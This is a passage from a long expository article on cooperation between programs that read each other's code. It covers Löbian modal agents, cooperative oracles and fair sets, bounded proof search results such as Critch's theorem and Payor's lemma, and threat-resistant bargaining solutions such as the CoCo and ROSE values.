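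If this equilibrium is wasteful, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can improve on it with a conditional offer like LaVictoire's. They pick an outcome that is better for some of them and worse for none, and that they cannot improve further by randomising independently. Each agent plays its part in that outcome if it can prove that all the others will play theirs, and otherwise falls back on the old equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, they all find their proofs. If a player submits a different agent, that agent either plays the same part anyway or faces the old equilibrium, where it has nothing to gain by deviating.

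If the fallback agents also search for proofs, what happened in the worlds the chain passed through before the offer failed could affect their choices. Mennen's agents ignore those worlds and start the fallback as if the next world were world 0.

In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the offer could be to cooperate with probability 4/7, with defection as the fallback. The players' options then compare as follows:

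| Method | Average payoff to each | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Two PrudentBots | 2 | yes |
| A coin flip between CooperateBot and DefectBot | 3.25 | no |
| Cooperate with probability 4/7 if the other provably does | 3.29 | yes |
| Infinite series of deterministic agents | 5 | yes, but only with unlimited rank |

Randomising agents cannot close the gap between 3.29 and 5. Outcomes are efficient when the payoffs add up to 10, which requires exactly one player to defect every time. An agent that randomises its own action will sometimes prevent this, so only deterministic agents can achieve efficient outcomes, and they need unlimited rank to do so.

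The conditional offer also does not determine how much each player gets. In the bargaining game, either (3, 2) or (2, 3) could be the offer, and the theorem assumes that the players have picked the same one.

Mennen left two questions open. The first was whether every game has an efficient equilibrium if the players may also randomise over which agents they submit. The second was whether, with agents of limited rank, that extra randomising ever produces equilibrium payoffs that the players couldn't get by each submitting a single agent. Mennen had expected the first answer to show whether modal agents were a good model of coordination or worked well only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mennen came to think it plausible that efficient equilibria always exist but sometimes need unlimited rank, and wasn't sure what to make of that.

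One reader praised the work but doubted that it was worth developing further, because researchers were by then turning to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. A comment on Arbital's introduction to modal agents expresses the same view and adds that the evidence was against any deeply useful notion of the best modal agent, though such agents could still illustrate a few basic ideas in decision theory.

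### Fair sets

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, approached the problem with oracles instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. With an ordinary oracle, a program could query its own output and then output something else, making the oracle's answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random in borderline cases, so such a program outputs each answer half the time.

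If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each choose their best reply to the oracle's prediction, both defect, which is the Nash equilibrium. If each instead matches the other's probability of cooperating, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the result depends on the oracle. Garrabrant's group had been looking for an agent that would cooperate with a copy of itself under any oracle and that no opponent could exploit on average, even slightly. The matching agent meets only the second requirement, so the group also selected the oracle to give the players an efficient outcome among the consistent ones.

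*Cooperative Oracles* calls the bargaining theory behind this nonexploited bargaining. It is the general account of fair sets that came up in connection with LaVictoire's agents. An outcome r = (r₁, …, rₙ) lists every player's strategy, and fᵢ(r) is the set of strategies player i could use without feeling exploited. Player i's fair set Fᵢ contains the outcomes r for which rᵢ is in fᵢ(r), though the player may well be content to exploit others.

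The set fᵢ(r) must be non-empty and convex, meaning that if it contains two strategies, it contains every mixture of them. For continuity, fᵢ must have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of outcomes approaches r, and acceptable replies to them approach some strategy, that strategy must be an acceptable reply to r.

These conditions prevent the kind of deadlock that arises when one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. In this continuous version, the promises are p = q and q = 1 − p, and both hold at p = q = 1/2.

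Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of players, and the existence proof then takes four steps:

1. Combine the rules into one, f(r) = f₁(r) × … × fₙ(r). It satisfies the same three conditions, so by Kakutani's theorem some outcome r belongs to f(r). Such an outcome is in every player's fair set, so the intersection F of the fair sets is not empty.
2. F is a closed subset of the set of all outcomes, which is itself closed and bounded. Any continuous utility function therefore reaches a maximum on F.
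3. Let S₁ be the set of points in F that are best for player 1, S₂ the points in S₁ that are best for player 2, and so on. None of these sets is empty.
4. Any point r in Sₙ is efficient within F. Suppose another point in F were better for some players and worse for none, and let player i be the first who gains. The players before i would get the same at both points, so the new point would be in Sᵢ₋₁ (or in F, if i = 1). But r is already the best point there for player i, which is a contradiction.

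Step 3 favours player 1, but only to prove that an efficient point exists. The procedure itself may select any efficient point in F.

### A worked example

The examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma with utilities U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q. A player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2, so both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If each player objects only when the other gets more, player 1 accepts any outcome with p ≤ q and player 2 accepts any outcome with q ≤ p. Both conditions hold only when p = q, and the best such outcome is full cooperation.

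Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Player 1 then claims 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for itself and leaves 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 for player 2. Each player also applies a slope of 0.1, so player 1 accepts an outcome if

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁).

Substituting the utilities gives 0.69 + 1.2q ≥ 2.1p, or p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. Player 2's condition is the same with p and q swapped. The outcomes that satisfy both conditions form a kite, and both hold with equality at its far corner. There p = q and 70p = 40p + 23, so each player cooperates with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and gets a utility of 23/30, compared with 0.8 without the slope.

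Player 1 can implement its fair set with the rule f₁(p, q) = min(p, (40q + 23)/70), which leaves p alone if it is acceptable and lowers it otherwise. This works because the formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1, which may not be true for greedier claims. Suppose player 1 wants to cooperate only half the time, and so claims 1.5 for itself and leaves 0 for player 2. With the same slope, player 1 would want player 2 to get less than 0 whenever player 1 got less than 1.5. But if player 2 defects, the lowest payoff player 1 can give it is 0, by defecting too. No reply to defection would be fair by player 1's standard, so its claims don't define a valid fair set.

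Randomised refusals can also discourage unfair offers when one player makes a single offer. Suppose player 1 proposes a division of $100, player 2 considers an even split fair, and player 1 offers only $40. If player 2 refuses with probability 1/6, player 1 averages $50, the same as from a fair offer, and player 2 averages about $33. By refusing slightly more often, player 2 can make the unfair offer worth less to player 1 than a fair one, while still accepting it most of the time.

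### When several outcomes are fair

In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the fair sets leave one best outcome. If player 2 is instead the unconditional cooperator from the earlier example, the mutually fair outcomes are those with q = 1 and any p. They range from (1, 1), where player 1 cooperates, to (2, −1), where it defects. All of them are efficient, so no single outcome is best.

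Applying the players' ideas of fairness a second time runs into a difficulty. In the original game, each player can rule out outcomes by changing its own action. The argument fails when only the efficient outcomes are considered, because the players can no longer vary their actions independently.

Something similar happens in the bargaining game if each player names whichever deal the other is more likely to name, switching rapidly but continuously at 50%. It is consistent for both to name the first deal or for both to name the second, so the oracle has to select one. Since both players consult the same oracle, they will agree without the shared ordering that LaVictoire's agents needed. But the payoffs are (3, 2) under one oracle and (2, 3) under another.

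An outsider can cause the same problem. A follow-up in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds to the Prisoner's Dilemma a third player who has no actions and whose utility is −U₁ − U₂. Any change that helps the first two players hurts the third, so every outcome becomes efficient, and two players who merely match each other might both defect.

The proposed repair handles players in order of dependence. The two original players' utilities and fair sets don't depend on what the onlooker does, so those two first agree on an efficient outcome. The procedure then treats their actions as fixed and moves on to the players who depend on them. But a reader pointed out that the problem returns if the onlooker has even a tiny influence, such as having to give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to whichever of the two players it chooses, because everyone then depends on everyone else. Garrabrant's group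 agreed and had no solution.

With infinitely many players, there may be no efficient outcome to select even after this repair. One example is an endless line of players with no first member. Each player outputs a probability, wants it to be high, and considers it fair to output half of its predecessor's number, or any number if the predecessor outputs 0. Either everyone outputs 0 or some player is the first to output more, and in both cases some player who outputs 0 would rather be first. The series therefore requires only that an outcome be a limit of efficient ones for each player, which in this case allows everyone to output 0.

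### Distributed cooperation

*Distributed Cooperation* (2018) describes a procedure by which players can find an efficient outcome themselves, without a cooperative oracle selecting one from outside the game. The idea had circulated at MIRI for games with two players and two actions each, and the post extends it to any finite number of players and actions.

The procedure cuts each player's set of strategies into small pieces. A cell is a combination of one piece per player, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the cells are small squares. Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at their centres and breaks ties in favour of cells that are better for others and worse for nobody. A player rules out a cell if its rule would make it depart from every outcome inside. The players then eliminate cells in rounds:

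1. A random draw divides the cells that are already out among the players, and each player must keep its share ruled out.
2. Within that limit, each player may change its rule to eliminate more cells, starting with the one it likes least.
3. If some player can't comply, or nobody can eliminate anything, the players draw again. They stop when only one cell is left.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with utilities 2q − p and 2p − q, and cut each player's probability of cooperation at one half. The payoffs at the centres of the four cells are:

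| | Player 2 low | Player 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 low | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| Player 1 high | −0.25, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Player 2 eliminates the top right cell by cooperating less whenever player 1's probability is low, and player 1 eliminates the bottom left cell in the same way. Both now want to eliminate the top left cell, but neither can, because their rules are continuous. When player 1's probability is low, player 2 must accept at least one value of its own probability, so it can't reject both cells in the top row. For the same reason, player 1 can't reject both cells in the left column.

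A new draw can solve this by swapping the players' duties. Player 2 must now rule out the bottom left cell, and can also rule out the top left one by always raising its own probability when it is low. Player 1 rules out the top right cell by cooperating more when player 2's probability is high, which leaves only the bottom right cell.

The last remaining cell is always efficient compared with the other cells. If another cell were better for some players and worse for none, every player would rank it higher than the last one, so no player could have eliminated it first.

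The harder part is to show that the procedure never gets stuck permanently. Suppose at least two cells remain, and number the players from 1 to n. If the cell that player n likes least differs from some other remaining cell in player n's own piece, that other cell can serve as a backup. Player n can then reject every cell whose piece for player n differs from the backup's by moving its strategy towards the backup. Player n − 1 rejects the cells that match the backup in player n's piece but not in its own, and so on down to player 1. A draw that assigns the cells this way lets player n eliminate its least favourite. If all the remaining cells have the same piece for player n, the same argument applies to player n − 1, and so on. Two different cells must differ in at least one player's piece, so some player can always eliminate a cell given a suitable draw.

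According to the post, taking over another player's cells has no downside, since no outcome in those cells was possible anyway. But in the example, player 2 ends up cooperating whatever player 1 does, and player 1 would do better by defecting if it could drop the duty it took over. The outcome lasts only if the players are bound to the procedure.

A reader found a flaw in the use of centres. Suppose the centre of one cell gives three players (2, 2, 3), and the centre of another gives (100, 100, 2.9999999). The third player slightly prefers the first cell, so the procedure can end there, although the second cell may contain an outcome worth (100, 100, 3). Making the cells smaller doesn't guarantee a better result. The post's author proposed a weaker test, which accepts an outcome if no other outcome improves on it by more than some small amount for every player. This test also removes the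 need for the tie-breaking rule, a rule the reader had thought unlikely to emerge from a general theory of decisions. But (2, 2, 3) still passes the weaker test, because the third player has almost nothing to gain.

The same reader suggested rebuilding the procedure from Löbian agreements, with agents that eliminate cells by proving things about each other. Part of the original aim had been to bring cooperative oracles closer to the proof-based cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proving agents would probably need a stronger theory for each round, because they would have to prove that their counterparts will stay out of the cells already eliminated, much as LaVictoire's agents have to prove that earlier searches failed.

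## Proof searches of limited length, 2016–2023

Modal agents search every proof in PA, which no computer can do. A real program has to stop at some proof length, and it isn't obvious that Löbian cooperation survives this limit. Suppose two copies of FairBot read only proofs of up to k characters. Each seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on without end, which would not fit within any finite limit. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty how this match would end. Around 95% guessed that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

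They cooperate if k is large enough. Slepnev had worked out proofs with length limits for his own programs in 2010, and Andrew Critch proved a general theorem in 2016.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose PA proves that, for every large enough k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, by Critch's theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

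For two copies of FairBot with limit k, let p(k) be "both copies cooperate" and let f(k) be a little less than k. If p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), both searches succeed and both copies cooperate, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so the theorem applies.

Critch's theorem needs the parameter k because a version of Löb's theorem for a single fixed limit would prove every statement. If the limit is 1,000 characters, for example, PA proves "if A has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then A" for every statement A, even a false one. Either A has such a proof, and PA proves A, or it has none, and PA can confirm this by checking every string up to that length. Critch's theorem instead requires one proof that covers all large k at once. Applying that proof to a particular k only means writing k into it, which takes about log k characters, so f must grow faster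 than log k.

The proof follows Löb's while keeping track of proof lengths. Its self-referential sentence amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. PA proves this sentence for all large k in one proof of fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large enough k the result fits within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

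The theorem also assumes that the proof system can express any computable function, write the number k in about log k characters, and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. The main assumption, in the version that Critch and colleagues use, is that there is a constant e such that, for any proof of k characters, a second proof of at most e × k characters verifies that the first is valid. This is the bounded counterpart of the rule □A → □□A. They consider it realistic because a computer can check a formal proof in time proportional to its length. Critch's original theorem allows the second proof to be much longer, but then requires f to grow faster.

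### FairBots with different limits

Suppose player 1's FairBot has limit m and player 2's has limit n. If m has 10,000 arbitrary digits and n is 1,000, the proofs that player 2's program reads are too short to contain m. Critch therefore lets each program search further when its opponent's code is long. A program with limit k reads proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Under the assumption about the resources that checking requires, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

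1. Let p(k) be the statement that the two programs cooperate whenever both of their limits are above k.
2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most (log k)² characters. By writing m and n into it, we get a proof that these two particular programs cooperate. It is about four times as long, plus a few multiples of log m and log n.
3. Each program's code contains its limit, so the opponent's extra allowance grows with that limit and covers the longer proof. Both searches succeed, both programs cooperate, and p(k) is true.
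4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 for all large k at once. By the bounded theorem, p(k) holds for all large k.

Two programs therefore cooperate whenever both their limits are above some threshold, however unequal those limits are. Their source code can also differ, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list calculating such lengths as an open problem. Their programs try all strings in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a more sensible search could run on an ordinary computer.

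### Small changes that reverse the outcome

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with three programs that differ from it only slightly:

| Program | Looks for a proof that | If it finds one | Otherwise | Two copies, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | the opponent cooperates | cooperates | defects | both cooperate |
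| CUPOD | the opponent defects | defects | cooperates | both defect |
| CIMCIC | if it cooperates, so does the opponent | cooperates | defects | both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if it cooperates, the opponent defects | defects | cooperates | both defect |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. A proof that both copies defect would make them both defect, so the theorem that makes two DUPOCs cooperate makes two CUPODs defect. CUPOD's choice can also depend on its proof length limit. Against DefectBot, it cooperates if the limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, and defects if the limit is a billion.

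The work is also meant to apply to institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first consider moving from a CUPOD-like policy to a DUPOC-like one.

The authors set DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, which Duclaux and colleagues later refuted. Because CooperateBot never defects, "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is equivalent to "DIMCID defects". DIMCID therefore defects if it can prove that it defects. By the bounded theorem it can, so a program designed to pre-empt exploitation exploits an opponent that always cooperates.

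The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD took longer to prove. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but an arbitrary proof system might treat the symbols for cooperation and defection differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2026 for a system that treats the two symbols alike. In such a system, swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. The programs therefore take opposite actions, and DUPOC is the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

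Both proof searches fail when CUPOD plays DUPOC. CUPOD cooperates only because it finds no proof, and DUPOC can't prove within its limit that CUPOD's search will fail. Bargaining agents face the same problem whenever a later offer depends on an earlier search having failed.

### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch publicised a shortcut found by James Payor. Payor's lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it provably cooperates, it really does. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. PA proves each of these lines:

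1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two rules for the box.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first rule.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

The lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence and never uses the rule □A → □□A. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch's first post on the lemma, estimates that it shortens a proof of group cooperation from roughly 18 lines of logic to 6. In the post's example, each of three agents cooperates if it can prove that if there is a proof, acceptable to all three, that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate. Together, the three agents' rules imply the lemma's assumption.

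For two players, the same idea gives a new definition of fairness. An opponent betrays a player by defecting even though there is a proof that the player cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If A means that player 1 cooperates and B means that player 2 cooperates, then a fair player 1 satisfies A ↔ □(□A → B).

Suppose you are player 1 and both players are fair. If there is a proof that you cooperate, there is also a proof that you don't betray your opponent, because betrayal requires defecting. A fair player with that proof cooperates, so your opponent never betrays you. You worked this out from your opponent's code, so you have a proof of it and therefore cooperate.

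Löb's theorem shows that two ordinary FairBots also cooperate, but it doesn't give either player a line of thought to follow.

The new kind of fair player is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that the player cooperates, which makes □A true. If PA is sound, B is true as well.

Any group that satisfies the condition of Payor's lemma also satisfies Löb's, because line 4 of the lemma's proof is the assumption of Löb's theorem. The lemma therefore doesn't extend cooperation to agents that Löb's theorem misses. Two ordinary FairBots satisfy Löb's condition directly, but showing that they satisfy Payor's requires Löb's theorem. A mixed pair is easier. In *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, Payor pairs a FairBot with an agent that looks for a proof of □A → B. The FairBot is programmed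 to cooperate if A is provable, which is what the other agent needs to prove. Payor had hoped to go beyond Löb's theorem, but noticed at the end of the post that the mechanism "really does echo" it.

Results for versions with length limits are less certain. Payor proposed an agent that tries longer and longer proofs and assumes that proving its own cooperation takes only a constant number of extra steps. He claimed that two such agents cooperate if their limits are large enough, but had not worked out the lengths precisely.

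*Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025, gives another reason for interest in the lemma. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on which proof system each agent uses, even if both agents are confident that both systems are sound. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. But the post notes that Critch's strategy needs a definition of cooperation in advance. The lemma, like Löb's theorem, therefore can't determine how the gains are divided.

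The lemma also does not help an agent prove that a search has failed. As with FairBot, it takes PA+1 to prove that a fair player defects against DefectBot.

### Longer limits instead of stronger theories

LaVictoire's bargaining agents depend on such proofs, because they reach a compromise only after their searches for better deals have failed. Critch and colleagues describe CDEBot, a simpler program with the same difficulty. It plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", that is even more harmful than defection. It looks first for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if it finds neither. They thought a bounded version might be easy to build but listed it as an open problem, since it wasn't clear how to apply the bounded theorem to a search that depends on another search's failure. They also listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open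 problem.

An advantage of length limits is that PA can prove that a search of up to L characters fails, by checking every string up to that length, whereas it can't prove that an unlimited search in PA fails. Suppose that player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and player 2 considers (2, 3) fair. Each program looks for its own favourite deal with limit L, and then for (2, 2) with a much larger limit M. If M is large enough for a proof that the first searches fail, the programs might not need PA+1.

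The obstacle is that the bounded theorem requires one proof for all large limits. There is a short proof from Player 2's code that it never names (3, 2), so a proof within the limit L that it does would yield a proof of a contradiction not much longer than L. For any particular L, PA can prove that no such proof of a contradiction exists. But a single PA proof covering every L would prove that PA is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

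A conditional statement seems to avoid this problem. Let p be "if PA has no proof of a contradiction in up to about L characters, then both programs name (2, 2)", where L and M both grow with the parameter k.

1. Suppose that p has a short proof and that PA has no contradiction of that length.
2. PA can then prove that it has none, by checking every string. Together with the proof of p, this gives a proof that both programs name (2, 2), and M is large enough to hold it.
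3. Both first searches fail, because success would give a contradiction. Both second searches succeed, so both programs name (2, 2), and p is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning for all large k at once, because it only supposes that there is no contradiction. By the bounded theorem, PA proves p for all large k. If PA is sound, the programs really do agree on (2, 2).

This is a sketch, and a full proof would have to track the length of every step. It suggests that longer limits can replace the stronger theories, but the limits would have to be enormously longer. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so a proof that checks them one by one needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ characters. Each further fallback would require a similar increase. As with the stronger theories, the players would have to raise their limits at compatible rates.

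Shorter proofs that a search fails may exist, but Duclaux and colleagues show that they don't always fit within the search's own length limit. Their example is a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, and no proof within its limit can show that it defects. More generally, a proof that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to n characters must itself have at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues describe whether about n characters are enough as an open question, and the outcomes of some of their matches depend on the answer.

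The same question arises for a program that searches proofs from shortest to longest and takes the first deal it can prove its opponent will choose. Even if there is a proof that the opponent will name (2, 2), the program may not name it too, because it may already have stopped at a shorter proof about another deal. To rule this out, the argument above would need a proof of some length n that PA has no contradiction of length n or less. Checking every string up to length n takes a proof far longer than n, so raising the limit doesn't help. Such programs might still agree, but this argument can't show it unless PA has much shorter proofs of its own consistency up to a given length.

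## Threats and the point from which gains are measured, 2022–2024

The agents described so far take the outcome without a deal as given. LaVictoire's, for example, fall back on a Nash equilibrium, which he assumed to be unique. But programs can also prove what they will do if talks fail, so a player can choose its fallback to influence the negotiation.

Suppose that player 1 in the bargaining game can also harm player 2. Doing so rules out a deal and lowers player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by 0.2. Once talks have failed, player 1 only loses by doing this, so no equilibrium includes it. But player 1 can submit a program that harms player 2 whenever there is no deal. The disagreement point is then (−0.2, −1) instead of (0, 0), and Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the gains over that point, moves from (2.5, 2.5) to (2.9, 2.1). If the harm lowers player 2's payoff by h and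 player 1's by c, player 1's share rises by (h − c)/2 until the share reaches 3. A threat therefore benefits player 1, who never has to carry it out, whenever it would hurt player 2 more than player 1.

Nash had built this into his theory by 1953. Kalai and Kalai (2011) recount in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that his players first choose hypothetical strategies, called threats, and the bargaining solution then measures gains from the outcome those threats would produce.

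### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai study the case in which players can pay each other in money that both value equally. If an outcome pays A to player 1 and B to player 2, each payoff splits into two parts:

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

The first part is the same for both players, so they agree on how to maximise it. The second part is a zero-sum game. Let M be the largest joint total, and let z be the most that player 1 can guarantee itself in the zero-sum game, randomising if necessary. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value gives player 1 M/2 + z and player 2 M/2 − z.

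In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Player 1 earns $3 per customer and player 2 earns $1, and they share the customers if they go to the same place. They earn the most together, $680, when player 1 takes the beach and player 2 the airport. In the zero-sum game both go to the beach, where they would earn $300 and $100, so z is half the difference, or $100. The CoCo value is ($440, $240), so player 1 pays player 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

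Nobody makes a threat here, because both vendors would choose the beach anyway. To see what a threat does, let the players in the bargaining game sign a contract for the fair coin flip, worth 2.5 to each, and let player 1 have the harmful option:

| | Player 2 signs | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 signs | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 does harm | −0.2, −1 | −0.2, −1 |

The largest total is 5. Half the payoff difference is 0 everywhere in the top row and 0.4 everywhere in the bottom row, so player 1 can guarantee 0.4 by doing harm. The CoCo value is therefore (2.9, 2.1). The players sign, and player 2 pays 0.4 to player 1 for not carrying out the threat. If the harm reduced player 2's payoff by 6.2 instead of 1, the payment would be 3, and player 2 would end up with −0.5, which is worse than never meeting player 1.

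Many economists would accept that result. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that for two players with transferable payoffs, all the major solutions in which players choose their threats give the same answer. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, present a related value for any number of players as a measure of what each position is worth, including the power to threaten. But an agent that uses such a value to divide gains gives everyone it deals with a reason to invent new ways of hurting it.

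### Which assumption to drop

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor made this objection in a 2022 series of posts on bargaining. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the example of a player who has an option they don't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Having that option gets the first player a payment of $500.

Kalai and Kalai had shown that only the CoCo value meets five conditions. The joint total must be as large as possible. A player who is ahead in every outcome must get more. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add it to that player's value. New options that only mix old ones must change nothing, and an extra option must never lower its owner's value. In the example above, the argument that player 1 must get at least 2.9 goes like this:

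1. Suppose that player 1 can only do harm, and that player 2 has an extra button that pays (2.9, 2.1). Player 1 is 0.8 ahead in every outcome, so its value must be at least 0.8 higher. The button makes a total of 5 possible, so player 1 gets at least 2.9.
2. Give player 1 the option of signing. An extra option can't lower its value, so it still gets at least 2.9.
3. Take away player 2's button. Losing an option can't raise player 2's value, so player 2 still gets at most 2.1. The total is still 5, so player 1 still gets at least 2.9.

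Diffractor rejects the second step. It may make sense to make concessions to an opponent that chance has locked into doing harm, but that doesn't justify making them to one that could sign. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, supports the objection. If one car has never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Adding a wheel gives that car's driver another option but leaves the driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that the driver sometimes swerve.

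Diffractor's first alternative requires the fallback to be an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The players then split any further gains equally. In the table above, signing is always better for player 1 than doing harm, so the only equilibrium is for both to sign, and player 2 pays nothing. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

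But a game can have many equilibria. In the original bargaining game, every deal is an equilibrium, so the fallback could already be (3, 2) or (2, 3), with no gains left to split. With more than two players, it's also unclear what a coalition could get by itself, since that depends on whether the others work together.

A reader questioned the premise that harsh fallbacks aren't credible. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may well choose one with a harsh fallback, because that policy earns more. The reader suggested measuring gains from the outcome when real negotiations fail, but noted that players who always agree never learn what that outcome is.

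### The ROSE value

Diffractor's main proposal, from September 2022, was the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It also assumes transferable payoffs. Imagine that player 1 moves first and commits to an action, possibly a randomised one. Player 2 knows the probabilities and chooses the reply that pays it most, counting any payment from player 1. Player 1 can therefore obtain the reply with the largest joint total by paying player 2 just enough to match its best unpaid reply. Let S₁ be the most player 1 can keep in this way:

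S₁ = the maximum, over player 1's actions, of (the largest joint total given that action) − (player 2's best payoff given that action).

Player 2 then guarantees player 1 S₁, proposes the best joint plan in the whole game, and keeps M − S₁. S₂ is the corresponding amount when player 2 moves first. Averaging over the two orders gives player 1 (M + S₁ − S₂)/2 and player 2 (M + S₂ − S₁)/2.

In the table above, if player 1 commits to signing, the largest total is 5 and player 2's best payoff is 2.5, so player 1 can keep 2.5. If it commits to harm, the total is −1.2 and player 2's best payoff is −1, which leaves player 1 with −0.2. So S₁ and S₂ are both 2.5, and each player gets 2.5. The threat is worthless because it lowers the joint total at least as much as it lowers player 2's best payoff.

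Resistance to threats doesn't always help the weaker player. For the hot-dog vendors, S₁ is $580 and S₂ is $140, so player 2 does much worse than under the CoCo value:

| Game | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip contract, no harmful option | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Coin-flip contract, player 1 can do harm | 2.9, 2.1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Hot-dog vendors | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |

Diffractor proved that the ROSE value always divides the largest possible total, varies continuously with the payoffs, and gives each player at least its security value. It also stays the same if every player receives buttons that destroy the others' payoffs without lowering the presser's own, however powerful the buttons are. However, extra options can hurt a player unless that player moves first.

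The extension to more players averages over every order in which they could move. Diffractor first tried a simpler extension, which treated any two opposing coalitions as two large players and gave each individual its Shapley value. It failed in a game whose players are several housemates and a bomb. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and the housemates lose everything if it explodes. Nearly every coalition does worse with the bomb as a member, because the coalition's total then includes the bomb's loss from not exploding. The bomb's Shapley value is therefore close to −1, so it explodes, which guarantees it 0.

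Without transferable payoffs, a related rule gives (2.5, 2.5) in the original bargaining game, and making the disagreement point worse for either player does not change this outcome. The disagreement point matters only if it limits what the other side can ask for. If player 2 could get 2.2 without a deal, player 1 could demand at most 2.8, and the outcome would move to (2.4, 2.6), whereas Nash's solution would give (2, 3). But games with curved or angular frontiers can have several ROSE points, and the players would then have to bargain over which to use.

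Diffractor's largest unsolved problem was conditional threats, which do damage only if the other player doesn't give in. These can still raise a player's ROSE value, though in proportion to what the player would gain by carrying out the threat, not to the harm threatened. A player that could gain $10 by costing its opponent $100 would get about $10 for holding back. Diffractor later described a candidate solution that provably avoids the problem but still needed much work. It also remained open whether simple conditions uniquely determine the ROSE value in general, and how to extend it to players with private information.

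One reader raised the case of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. If the customer can only offer money, the ROSE value gives the customer almost the whole benefit, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away, so a refusal to sell counts much like a threat. The CoCo value would split the benefit equally. The reader's solution was for the baker to agree on a price before baking, when the baker could still save the cost of the ingredients by not baking.

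### Refusing ultimatums at random

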